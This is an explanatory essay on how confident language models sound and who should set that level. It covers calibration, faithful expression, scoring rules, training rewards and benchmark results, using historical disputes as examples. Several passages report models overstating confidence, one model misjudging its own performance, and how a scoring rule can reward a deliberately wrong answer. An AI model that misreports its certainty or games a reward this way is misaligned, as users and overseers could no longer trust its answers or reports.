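# How confident a language model should sound, and who should decide

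## What it means for a language model to state its confidence

A language model is a computer program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in reply. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models, and people ask them factual questions every day. "The battle took place in 1346", "the battle probably took place in 1346" and "I'm about 60% sure it was 1346" give the same year but express different degrees of confidence in it. The degree an answer expresses, through a number, a word such as "probably" or just its tone, is its stated confidence. The companies that make models can raise or lower it. This leaves two questions, what level to aim for and who should choose it. The first is hardest where people dispute the answer.

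### Right, sure, and sure-sounding

Stated confidence is easy to confuse with two other quantities: the chance that the answer is right, and the model's internal confidence, meaning how sure the model is by its own workings. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives an example of an obscure fact, the American television station on which the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* made its debut. If a model replies, without qualification, that it was station A, its stated confidence is close to 100%. If it is asked the same question twenty more times and names station A in eight replies and other stations in twelve, its internal confidence in station A is 40%. If one in four of its answers is right across a few hundred equally obscure questions with the same 40% rate of repetition, the chance that the answer is right is about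 25%.

The 25% is a frequency over a batch of similar answers, since station A itself either is the right station or isn't. It will shift somewhat with the choice of batch.

Internal confidence is also an estimate. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, use a version of the repetition method above. They draw further replies to the same question, have another language model check which of them contradict a given sentence, and take one minus the contradicting share as the internal confidence in that sentence. Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models*, list other methods, including the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer and separate classifiers that predict uncertainty from the model's internal representations. These methods can disagree,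 and none of them depends on the model feeling sure of anything. Repetition measures only how consistent the replies are, so a model that has thoroughly learned a false fact will get a high confidence score for it.

### Calibration and faithful expression

Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often its answers are right. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and 70 of them are right, it is well calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. Statisticians have scoring rules that reward calibration, but calibration is limited because it describes a batch of answers rather than any single one. Yona and colleagues point out that a model that assigns 60% to every answer, and is right 60% of the time, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the reader tell its right answers from its wrong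 ones.

Faithful expression is the match between stated confidence and internal confidence, and it applies answer by answer. Yona and colleagues give it a practical reading: "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably give the same answer on a second asking, and "I am uncertain" that it might well give a conflicting one. *MetaFaith* (2025) turns the idea into a score. It breaks a response into $N$ separate assertions, $A_1$ to $A_N$, and gives each one two numbers between 0 and 1: $\text{dec}$, for how decisive the wording is, and $\text{conf}$, for the model's internal confidence. The score is one minus the average gap:

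$$F = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left|\text{dec}(A_n) - \text{conf}(A_n)\right|$$

Its example is the response "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961". Suppose the conveyed confidence and the model's internal confidence are both 1 for the first assertion, while for the birth year they are about 0.4 and 0.95. The gaps are 0 and 0.55, and the score is 0.725. Obama was born in 1961, so nothing in the response is false, but it loses marks because "possibly" expresses more doubt than the model's repeated answers show.

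An answer can therefore pass one test and fail the other. If the model in the television example had put its answer at 40%, it would have been faithful but still overconfident, because only a quarter of such answers are right. A false answer that the model repeats every time and states without reservation is also perfectly faithful. Yona and colleagues call such answers "honest mistakes" and say that only more knowledge can remove them.

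### An answer with no hedge

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens a claim, such as "perhaps" or "some historians argue". A flat assertion is a claim with no hedge and no number. Readers still infer a level of confidence from a flat assertion. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) defines decisiveness as how certain an assertion "sounds" to a reader, and borrows a table from psycholinguistics that pairs hedges with ranges of probability. On any such scale, a fluent sentence with no hedge ranks near the top.

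Readers have little besides a language model's wording to tell them how certain it is, because, as Ghafouri and colleagues stress, its internal certainty is hidden in the computation. They had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, judge political claims that professional fact-checkers had already rated, then compared the model's internal certainty with how assertive people found model explanations. The two were only weakly related, and when internal certainty was low, the explanations sounded much surer than they should have.

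Newer models do hedge, but it is unclear how much a particular hedge conveys. Liu and Cohan tested whether models use expressions such as "perhaps" and "I think" consistently, even if a human reader would interpret them differently. Across 13 models and 11 sets of questions, they computed the average internal confidence behind each expression, counting the absence of a hedge as an expression too. The averages held up fairly well within one set of questions but less well when applied to a different set. For GPT-5, now a generation old, the typical error rose from 0.11 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models seemed to rank the expressions in a stable order from more to less sure, but much of that stability came from the contrast between hedging and not hedging. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences, the rank correlation between question sets for one model, Qwen3-32B, fell from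 0.88 to 0.27. The presence of a hedge therefore probably tells a reader something about the model's confidence, but the choice of hedge adds rather little.

A model's wording can also become more or less confident while its knowledge stays the same. *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration* (Mielke, Szlam and colleagues, 2020) is an early demonstration of this. It studied BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot. On a large set of trivia questions, BlenderBot got 4.8% right but answered about 29% confidently, and only 14% of those confident answers were correct. The researchers wanted to change how sure its answers sounded without changing their substance. They trained a second component to predict, from the chatbot's internal representations, how likely each answer was to be right. Then they fine-tuned the chatbot so that a control signal set how sure its reply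 sounded, and used the prediction to choose the signal. The chatbot then gave replies like "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles."

BlenderBot is an old model, but developers can still change a model's stated confidence through further training or a line of instructions placed before the conversation. Liu and Cohan, for example, told their models to hedge at most once per sentence, and only when uncertain. Because readers take an answer that doesn't mention confidence as highly confident, a company that doesn't decide how confident its model should sound is still, in effect, choosing a level.

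### Settled, open and interpretive questions

Most of this research uses trivia questions, which have known answers, and Yona and colleagues explicitly set contested claims aside. Claims can be contested in several different ways, and the right level of confidence plausibly depends on which one applies. On a settled question, specialists agree about the evidence, even if other people deny the answer. On an open question, specialists disagree because the evidence is inconclusive. On an interpretive question, they largely agree on the facts but argue over definitions, how much weight to give the facts, or what they mean.

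The Nazis and their collaborators murdered about six million Jews in the Holocaust, and this figure is settled. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *How Many People did the Nazis Murder?* breaks it down into approximately 2.7 million at five killing centres, about 2 million in mass shootings and related massacres, 800,000 to 1,000,000 in ghettos and camps, and at least 250,000 in other acts of violence. No single German document gives a total, so historians calculate it from many surviving Nazi records and from population figures before and after the war.

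Their totals differ a little. Yad Vashem's *Estimated Jewish Losses In The Holocaust*, from the Israeli remembrance centre, adds up losses by country to get a total between 5,596,000 and 5,860,000. Raul Hilberg reached 5.1 million and Jacob Lestchinsky 5,957,000. These differences have ordinary causes. Hilberg started from the Jewish populations of 1937 and Lestchinsky from those of 1939, borders moved during the war, and the data for Poland and the Soviet Union are less exact than those for a small community like Norway's. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Who came up with the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust?*, Yad Vashem's researchers find that every serious academic study puts the total between five and six million. Separate work to identify the victims by name supports this range. Yad Vashem had identified five million of them by November 2025, as The Algemeiner's *Names of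 5 Million of 6 Million Jews Killed in Holocaust* (2025) reported.

Some people still deny that about six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust, and Aish's *How We Know Six Million Jews Died in the Holocaust* describes this denial spreading from the fringe to mainstream platforms. The denial doesn't make the question unsettled, because that depends on whether specialists disagree over the evidence. But even on a settled question, how confident a model should sound depends on how precise the claim is. A model can state "about six million" without qualification, but it should qualify the exact total of 5,820,960 that the scholar Jacob Robinson published in 1972.

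The fate of the Princes in the Tower is an open question. In 1483 the Duke of Gloucester placed his nephews, the twelve-year-old king Edward V and his nine-year-old brother Richard, in the Tower of London. In June Parliament declared them illegitimate, in July the Duke took the crown as Richard III, and the boys disappeared. *The Princes in the Tower*, by Historic Royal Palaces, the charity that runs the Tower, reports that many people believe the boys were murdered that autumn, and adds that "we will probably never know" who did it. It lists four suspects besides Richard III, among them Henry VII, who overthrew him. Thomas More wrote the first account of the killing some thirty years later, and his version suited the new dynasty.

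Davis (2025), in *The Princes in the Tower*, notes that most historians think Richard was responsible, despite the lack of hard evidence. Counter (2025), in *Did Richard III really kill his nephews?*, interviewed people on both sides. Michael Hicks cannot conceive that a usurper would have let a former king live, while Philippa Langley, who led the search that found Richard's grave, believes the boys survived. The newest evidence is a will of 1522, which the historian Tim Thornton found in the National Archives. In it Margaret Capell left her son a chain that had belonged to Edward V. Capell was the sister-in-law of James Tyrell, who arranged the murder in More's account. Thornton, in *Sir William Capell and a Royal Chain* (2024), writes of a "probable murder" but allows that the chain may have reached the family in some neutral way. DNA tests on two children's skeletons that workmen found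 at the Tower in 1674 might not help much. Hicks told Counter that even a conclusive match would leave open who killed the boys and how.

A question can be open even when one answer is more likely than the others. In The Jerusalem Post's *Greatest murder mystery in English royal history closer to be solved?*, Thornton argues that historians of events like the disappearance of the Princes in the Tower have to work on a balance of probabilities, and he thinks the balance is tilting against Richard III. Answering "nobody knows" leaves out that judgment, and answering "Richard III had them killed" overstates it.

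Who invented the aeroplane is an interpretive question, because the answer depends mostly on what counts as a flight. The Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, on 17 December 1903, and Klein (2016), in *Who Was First in Flight?*, describes the common view as being that they were first. Historians of aviation generally agree, because the Wrights achieved powered flight under a pilot's control. Nearly three years later, on 23 October 1906, the Brazilian Alberto Santos-Dumont flew his 14-Bis in Paris for sixty metres at a height of two metres, without a ramp or a tow, as Pignatelli (2026) recounts in *Volar a dos metros de altura, lograr una distancia de sesenta*. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *A century on, Brazil still claims flight's first*, supporters of the Brazilian claim require an unaided take-off, independent witnesses and a day fixed in advance, and they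 hold that the Wrights fell short. Part of the dispute is factual, since Brazilians also claim that a slope or ramp helped the Wrights into the air.

A critic on Mississippi State University's *Alberto Santos-Dumont* page objects that Brazil's claim to the first flight holds only if the Wrights' flights are disqualified, and that any such "first" is true only with qualifications. Clément Ader had made some sort of powered hop well before Santos-Dumont. People who repeat a national tradition tend to assume the qualifications without stating them. In October 2026, Brazil's Senate held a special session for the 120th anniversary of the 14-Bis's first flight, which emphasized Santos-Dumont's role as a pioneer (Senado Notícias, *Santos Dumont é lembrado durante homenagem à Força Aérea Brasileira*, 2026).

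Calibration can be measured only on questions with an answer key, because measuring it means counting right answers. Among the running cases, historians can supply a key for the Holocaust figure, but nobody has one for the princes. For the aeroplane, somebody must choose a definition before writing the key. Somebody must also decide which of these kinds a question belongs to, and people with a stake in the answer will dispute that too. Holocaust deniers, for example, usually present a settled question as an open one.

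### What the level should match, and who may set it

A target level is the confidence that someone has decided a system should state on a given kind of question. What that level should match and who may set it are separate questions. A person can believe that stated confidence ought to match accuracy and still object to a single company setting the level for everyone. Those who could set it include the companies that train models, the deployers (the businesses and institutions that build products on a model and write its standing instructions), users, governments, courts and the public.

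There are five main views on what should determine how confident a language model sounds. The first is calibration, which means the model should sound as sure as its record of right answers warrants. The second is that it should need to be surer before it answers when a mistake would do more harm. The third is that it should match the confidence of experts in the relevant field, so it would state a historical claim flatly where historians agree and hesitantly where they are split. The fourth is that it should adjust how confident it sounds to the person asking, since a child and a professor may take the same "probably" differently. The fifth is that it should describe a dispute, including who holds which view and why, without giving a verdict.

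## The view that confidence should match how often the system is right

People who hold the calibration view want a language model's confidence to be judged the way a weather forecaster's is. A forecaster shouldn't announce a 70% chance of rain for effect. If it rains on far fewer than 70% of the days given that forecast, the number was too high, whatever the forecaster or the broadcaster would have liked.

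The main attraction of this view is that nobody has to choose how confident the model should sound. A company may want its model to sound authoritative, and a government may want it to sound doubtful about a massacre, but neither preference changes how many of the model's answers are right. Any other standard also misleads some readers. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right. If the model states 90% confidence in each, a reader who believes it expects 10 errors and gets 30. If it states 50%, the same reader rejects good answers or wastes time checking them.

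A model can meet this standard without knowing everything. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) calls it unrealistic to expect only true answers, and asks instead that a model report its chance of being right given its own limits. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one of them is less confident about the answers it gets wrong, only its users know which answers to check. Defenders add that a probability lets readers decide how much risk to take.

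### Why an honest number scores best

To train a model towards calibration, developers need a scoring rule, which is a formula for grading a stated probability once they know whether the answer was right. The best known is the squared penalty, or Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in 1950 in a weather journal. If the model reports a probability $r$, the penalty is $(1-r)^2$ when the answer is right and $r^2$ when it is wrong.

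Suppose the model's actual belief that its answer is right is $p$. The penalty it should expect is

$$p(1-r)^2 + (1-p)r^2 = (r-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term, $p(1-p)$, doesn't depend on the report. The term $(r-p)^2$ is zero when $r = p$ and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the probability it assigns. If $p = 0.7$, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.25 for reporting 0.9, and 0.30 for reporting 1.

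Under some reasonable-looking penalties, the honest report isn't the best one. Suppose the penalty is the plain gap, $1-r$ for a right answer and $r$ for a wrong one. With a belief of 0.7, an honest report then has an average penalty of 0.42, while a claim of certainty has one of only 0.30. Statisticians call a rule "proper" if no report does better on average than the honest one. The squared penalty and the logarithmic score are both proper, but the logarithmic score penalizes extreme reports much more heavily when they are wrong. For a wrong answer stated at 99%, the penalty is 0.98 under the squared rule and 4.6 under the logarithmic one. At 100%, the penalties are 1 and infinity. The same report is best under both rules, but whoever picks the rule still makes a fairly small choice about how heavily to penalize each miss.

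A proper scoring rule encourages a model to report its belief, even if that belief is inaccurate. But if a developer scores thousands of answers against an answer key, the same algebra holds with $p$ as the share of answers that are right. Training on the penalty therefore pushes the model's stated confidence towards that share.

### Training for calibration

Developers usually teach a model to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The standard reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, which neither penalizes wild guesses nor gives the model any credit for admitting that it is guessing.

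Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model give a confidence $q$ with each answer and subtracted the squared penalty from the standard reward. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward works out as

$$p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The best $q$ is therefore $p$, and among honestly labelled answers, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward. With the squared penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence in it. Under the combined reward, that answer gets 0, while an honest guess with a 30% chance of being right gets 0.09 on average. If the logarithmic score replaced the squared penalty, the same honest guess would average about −0.31, so the deliberately wrong answer would again score higher.

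The combined reward was tested on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with 20,000 questions that require facts from several paragraphs. In two thirds of the questions, one or both of the paragraphs the model needed had been removed. The main measure was expected calibration error, which is calculated by sorting the answers into bins by stated confidence, taking the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers, and averaging the gaps, weighted by bin size. The standard reward left an error of 0.37. The combined reward reduced it to 0.03, and accuracy fell only slightly, from 63.0% to 62.1%. Telling the conventionally trained model to think about its uncertainty first reduced the error only to 0.34.

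The gains were smaller on six question sets that weren't part of the training. The untrained model had an average error of 0.40 on these sets. Training with the standard reward raised it to 0.46, while the combined reward cut it to 0.21, which still leaves stated confidence about 20 points off.

It is hard to tell from their makers' reports how well calibrated the big commercial models are. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the documents for nine model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each reported results on dozens of tests but not calibration. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration, and showed that training on human preferences made it worse.

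### How well calibrated current models are

Michael and colleagues, a group of outside researchers, registered their analysis plan in advance and then tested 11 models, among them OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. On average, the models gave their preferred answer an 88% chance of being correct and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from the American law school admission test, where accuracy was only 58.6%, but nearly all of them were underconfident on easier questions about science trivia and school reading passages. Psychologists have known this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

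The same researchers varied only the difficulty of the task by asking the models to guess the age at which a person of a given sex and current age would die, and to state the chance that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true probability. For the one-year margin, the models reported a 34.2% chance on average, while the true figure was 9.6%. Models built to reason at length were much better calibrated over the whole test, with an average calibration error of about 0.04, compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models.

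ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each, and scored them with the squared penalty. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly reports 25% gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question (0.105). Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite at 0.367, though it was one of Google's newest models in the test. ffrench-Constant and colleagues also stress that the most accurate model isn't the best calibrated, but the two models in question are tied to three decimal places. The better evidence that accuracy and calibration come apart is that some fairly accurate models lost to the guesser.

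Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models as financial analysts by asking 41 questions, three times each, about a folder of invented company documents. Given only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels. Its answers at 90% or above averaged 94.5% confidence and were right 94.8% of the time, but its 20 answers in the eighties were right only 65% of the time. These figures probably overstate the overconfidence somewhat, because Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected correct answers in an unexpected format, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million".

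Faulty answer keys are a wider problem, since a right answer that the key marks wrong looks like overconfidence. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, checked every answer marked wrong when Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash took 100 trivia questions. One key gave the tennis player Jimmy Connors ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. After the corrections, both models were right a little over 90% of the time, with calibration errors of only 0.05 and 0.03. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for the best three models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, on the much harder task of filling gaps in proofs. Good models can therefore be close to calibrated on easy trivia, but their calibration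 gets worse as the questions get harder.

### The same answer, asked about differently

All these figures depend on how the researchers asked for the model's confidence. Meyer and colleagues kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words, or asked for the chance of being wrong and subtracted it from one. The reported confidence changed by 4 to 8 points on average. Between 4% and 9% of answers crossed the 80% threshold, which would change what users see in a product that shows only answers above it. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026), whose test models included some with only 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, found far less consistency. The confidence reported under two request formats had a correlation of 0.126, and the researchers had required at least 0.60 to call it a stable property.

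The scale a model uses to report its confidence also has an effect. Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models in *Beyond 0–100* and found that, on the usual 0 to 100 scale, the three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of all replies. A 0 to 20 scale separated right answers from wrong ones better. If a model uses only a few round numbers, the difference between 85% and 90% probably means very little.

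Users can also shift a model's stated confidence without intending to. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026), a short remark of praise or criticism before the question raised the stated confidence and weakened its link to the model's internal probabilities. In *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a small Llama model's first answer with a message urging it to change its answer. On one trivia set, the calibration error of its stated confidence rose from 22 to 42 points.

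A defender of calibration can reply that these faults lie in how confidence is measured and don't undermine the goal of matching confidence to accuracy. I think this is right about the goal, but a developer who calibrates a model under one fixed request has calibrated it only for that request. Users phrase things as they like and argue back, and most never ask for a number.

### Calibrated and uninformative

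Calibration alone doesn't determine how confident a system should be in a particular answer. As Yona and colleagues pointed out, a system that gives every answer 60% confidence can be calibrated but unhelpful. Suppose it gives 100 answers and 60 are right. A second system gives the same answers but assigns 90% confidence to 50 of them, of which 45 are right, and 30% to the other 50, of which 15 are right. The second system is also calibrated, and it is far more useful.

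The squared penalty does tell them apart. The system that always reports 60% pays

$$0.6 \times 0.4^2 + 0.4 \times 0.6^2 = 0.24$$

The system that sorts its answers has an average squared penalty of 0.09 for those at 90% and 0.21 for those at 30%, or 0.15 overall. These penalties come from the leftover term $p(1-p)$, which shrinks as a group of answers gets closer to all right or all wrong. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) shows the same thing by simulation. Over 100,000 simulated questions of varying difficulty, a program that reported 50% for every question had a calibration error of zero and a squared penalty of 0.25.

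The view is defensible if its supporters ask for a low squared penalty rather than calibration alone. But they have to give up some of the claim that the world determines how confident a system should be. The right confidence in the same answer can be 60% for one system and 90% for another, because it depends on how well each system can tell its good answers from its bad ones.

The level also depends on which answers go into the batch. A model could be well calibrated over all its history answers while being too sure about the fifteenth century and not sure enough about the twentieth. The hard-easy effect suggests that such errors often cancel out. Smaller batches would reveal them, but each batch would contain fewer answers to count, and somebody would have to decide how to divide the answers.

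### Words that sound surer than the number

DeVilling (2025), in *The Polite Liar*, objects that a model's confidence scores can match its accuracy while its replies still mislead readers. In his example, a model reports 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. But every reply reads "The answer is X", so people who see only the replies get a wrong answer 30% of the time with no warning. He blames training on human ratings, because raters tend to prefer fluent, complete answers to admissions of doubt.

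This is a strong objection to how researchers usually measure calibration, but a weaker one to the view itself. If a flat assertion conveys near certainty, then the wording of DeVilling's model is miscalibrated, since its sentences convey nearly 100% confidence and are right 70% of the time. The remedy is to calibrate the wording. In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates how confident a reply sounds, corrects that estimate using the model's record of right and wrong answers, looks up hedges that convey the corrected level, and has a language model rewrite the reply around them. In tests on five open models, the system cut calibration error by up to 58% on questions like the ones used to set it up. However, it needs a table of how much confidence each hedge conveys, and readers differ about that.

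### The case for faithful expression

Some researchers instead want a model's wording to match its internal confidence, a standard called faithful expression. Liu and Cohan take this to be the purpose of expressed confidence. A good argument for the standard is that a model misrepresents its own state if it replies "it was certainly station A" but would name another station if asked again, even if station A is correct. The standard also requires only what a system can do, since a model doesn't have to hedge "honest mistakes" that no internal signal reveals. And a developer can test for faithfulness on any question by asking it repeatedly, without an answer key.

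The two standards conflict whenever a model's internal confidence differs from how often it is right. In the earlier television example, a faithful model would express 40% confidence and a calibrated one 25%. The conflict is sharpest for errors that a model makes consistently. When Meyer and colleagues drew three more answers to each question, all three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors and two of Claude Sonnet 5's eight. A faithful model would state those mistakes without hedging, while a calibrated one would hedge them, provided its developer knew that this kind of question produces consistent errors.

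Calibration seems the better standard when there is a record of how often the model is right at each level of confidence. The reader wants to know about the television station, not about the model. If a developer knows that the model's 40% answers are right a quarter of the time, letting it report 40% withholds useful information. Without a record, faithfully expressing the model's internal confidence may be the only option.

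One difficulty is that a model's "internal confidence" may not be a single quantity. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and measured the probability each model assigned to the words of its answer. For the same answers, the average probability was 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

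Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives another reason to doubt that confidence is a single quantity. The models he tested answered a question and rated their confidence. Later they saw their own answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or reply "I don't know". The ratings predicted that choice clearly better than they predicted whether the answer was right, even in models that reason at length. Probabilities computed from the answer options predicted correctness better than the ratings did. So a model's stated confidence might accurately reflect its readiness to stand by the answer, which isn't what a reader most needs to know. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes an older comparison of people and chatbots that shows how much such readiness can differ from performance. Google's Gemini predicted that it would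 identify about 10 of 20 hand-drawn sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards estimated that it had identified more than 14.

### Questions without an answer key

The hardest problem for the calibration view is that nobody can verify the answers to the kind of question people most want it to settle. Suppose a model puts the chance that Richard III had the Princes in the Tower killed at 80%. To compute the squared penalty, somebody has to enter a 1 if he did or a 0 if he didn't, and nobody knows which is correct.

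Researchers mostly leave such questions out. All the question sets that Damani and colleagues used have answer keys. Meyer and colleagues dropped one of their 100 trivia questions, about the origin of French fries, because its answer is disputed. Even the "unknowable" questions in ConfidenceBench, such as the colour of a kiosk on a particular Madrid street corner on 1 April 2026, have answers that the question-writer had checked. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense want every developer to publish calibration figures, but only for tasks with a clear test of correctness. They call the rest an open research problem.

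The view fails in a different way on interpretive questions. If a user asks who made the first aeroplane flight without saying what counts as one, an answer of "85% the Wright brothers" mixes confidence about what happened in 1903 with a guess about which definition the user has in mind. Counting the system's right answers can't establish how probable a definition is.

Defenders of calibration can reasonably reply that a model that has learned to state accurately how likely it is to be right on thousands of checkable questions may also do so on open ones, such as the question about the princes. Similarly, a forecaster with a good record in towns with rain gauges deserves some trust when forecasting for a valley without one.

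The evidence for this is mixed. The training that Damani and colleagues devised carried over to unfamiliar questions, but the error was seven times as large as on familiar ones. Liu and Cohan found that the confidence behind a given hedge shifts from one set of questions to another. Models also tend to be too sure on hard questions, a pattern called the hard-easy effect, which suggests they will be too sure about the fate of the princes, a very hard question. All of these tests moved between subjects such as trivia, science and mathematics, and none involved anything like weighing a will of 1522 against Thomas More's account. A closer test would take questions that divided historians until a new document settled them, and ask them of a model that had never seen the document.

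Some checks on a model's confidence don't need an answer key. At most one account of the princes' fate can be true, so the probabilities can't add up to more than 100%. If a model, asked about each separately, gives 70% to murder on Richard's orders, 30% to murder on Henry VII's and 25% to the boys' survival, the total is 125% and at least one figure is too high. When Damani and colleagues ran this check on their own models, the totals stayed close to 100% on familiar questions and went above it on unfamiliar ones, though by less than with standard training. Xia and colleagues propose related tests of whether a confidence estimate stays the same when only the wording of the request or the answer changes, and whether it changes when the meaning of the answer does. Across 11 models, most methods of estimating confidence did well on the tests of wording but badly on the test of meaning.

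Checks of this kind can show that a set of probabilities is wrong, but passing them doesn't show that it is right, because a model that puts the probability of Richard's guilt at 65% and one that puts it at 85% can both be consistent. A developer could also test the model on difficult historical questions with known answers. If only 80 in 100 of the answers it gives with 95% confidence are right, it shouldn't be 95% confident that Richard was guilty. This test would rule out the most extreme figures if the checkable questions resemble the case of the princes, which a historian has to judge.

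## The view that the cost of error should set the level

Suppose a language model is right to put the chance that Richard III had the Princes in the Tower killed at 80%. Someone writing a museum label still has to decide whether 80% is enough to print "Richard III had his nephews killed". People who hold the cost-of-error view think that the more harm a mistake would do, the surer a system should be before it states something without qualification.

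Most people already want to be more confident before they answer when a mistake would do more harm. A passer-by will say "the station is on the left" from a vague memory, but a pharmacist who is equally sure of a dose will look it up first. They may be equally well calibrated, but the pharmacist has a higher confidence threshold, which is the minimum probability of being right at which a speaker should answer rather than say they don't know.

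### A price for wrong answers

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed building such thresholds into the tests that developers use to compare models. Each question would come with a stated threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. If the chance of being right is $p$, the expected score for answering is

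$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

"I don't know" always scores 0, so answering pays only if $p$ is greater than $t$. For a claim with an 80% chance of being right, the scores work out as follows:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

The September 2025 text gives a penalty of 2 for $t = 0.75$, but its formula yields 3; a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026 (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*) has the correct figure. It also states the same rule more simply, giving 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and $t$ for "I don't know". At $t = 0.75$, saying "I don't know" scores better on average than giving an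 answer with less than a 75% chance of being right.

If a wrong answer does $L$ times as much harm as a right answer does good, both compared with saying nothing, a model should answer only when its confidence is above $L/(1+L)$. A developer who thinks a wrong dose is 99 times as bad as a right one is good should set this threshold at 99%.

Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty might reflect real harm, but call such a penalty impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In their tests, the thresholds can be arbitrary or even random, provided the question states them. The tests therefore measure whether a model can follow a threshold, but don't determine which threshold is right.

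It also leaves out hedges. An answer like "probably Richard III" falls between a flat assertion and "I don't know". Suppose a flat answer earns 1 point if right and loses 3 if wrong, while a hedged answer earns 0.6 if right, because the reader still has to check it, and loses 1 if wrong. At an 80% chance of being right, the flat answer has an expected score of 0.2 and the hedged one 0.28. With these invented figures, a system should say it doesn't know below 62.5%, hedge from there up to about 83%, and answer flatly above that. Costs can therefore determine how an answer should sound as well as whether to give one, but only if somebody also specifies them for hedged answers.

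### What the usual tests reward

Kalai and colleagues think models keep guessing partly because most tests in effect set the threshold at zero. They looked at ten benchmarks from the leaderboards of mid-2025, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many disciplines). Nine give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, language models grade replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10. Kalai and colleagues point out that even there, "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with factual errors gets a 5 or 6.

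The ranking of two OpenAI models from 2025 depends on the penalty for errors. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and only 20.8% wrong, because it declined to answer most of the questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks first, but a penalty of a tenth of a point per error would reverse the order. When told in the questions that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed almost every time, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's.

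The usual scoring can also discourage developers from fixing the problem. Kalai and colleagues tried a safeguard in which a model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two answers disagree. For Gemini 3 Pro, this lowered accuracy from 71% to 61%, because the safeguard withheld some right answers as well as wrong ones. But when the question stated a penalty of 1 point per error, the same safeguard raised the model's average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

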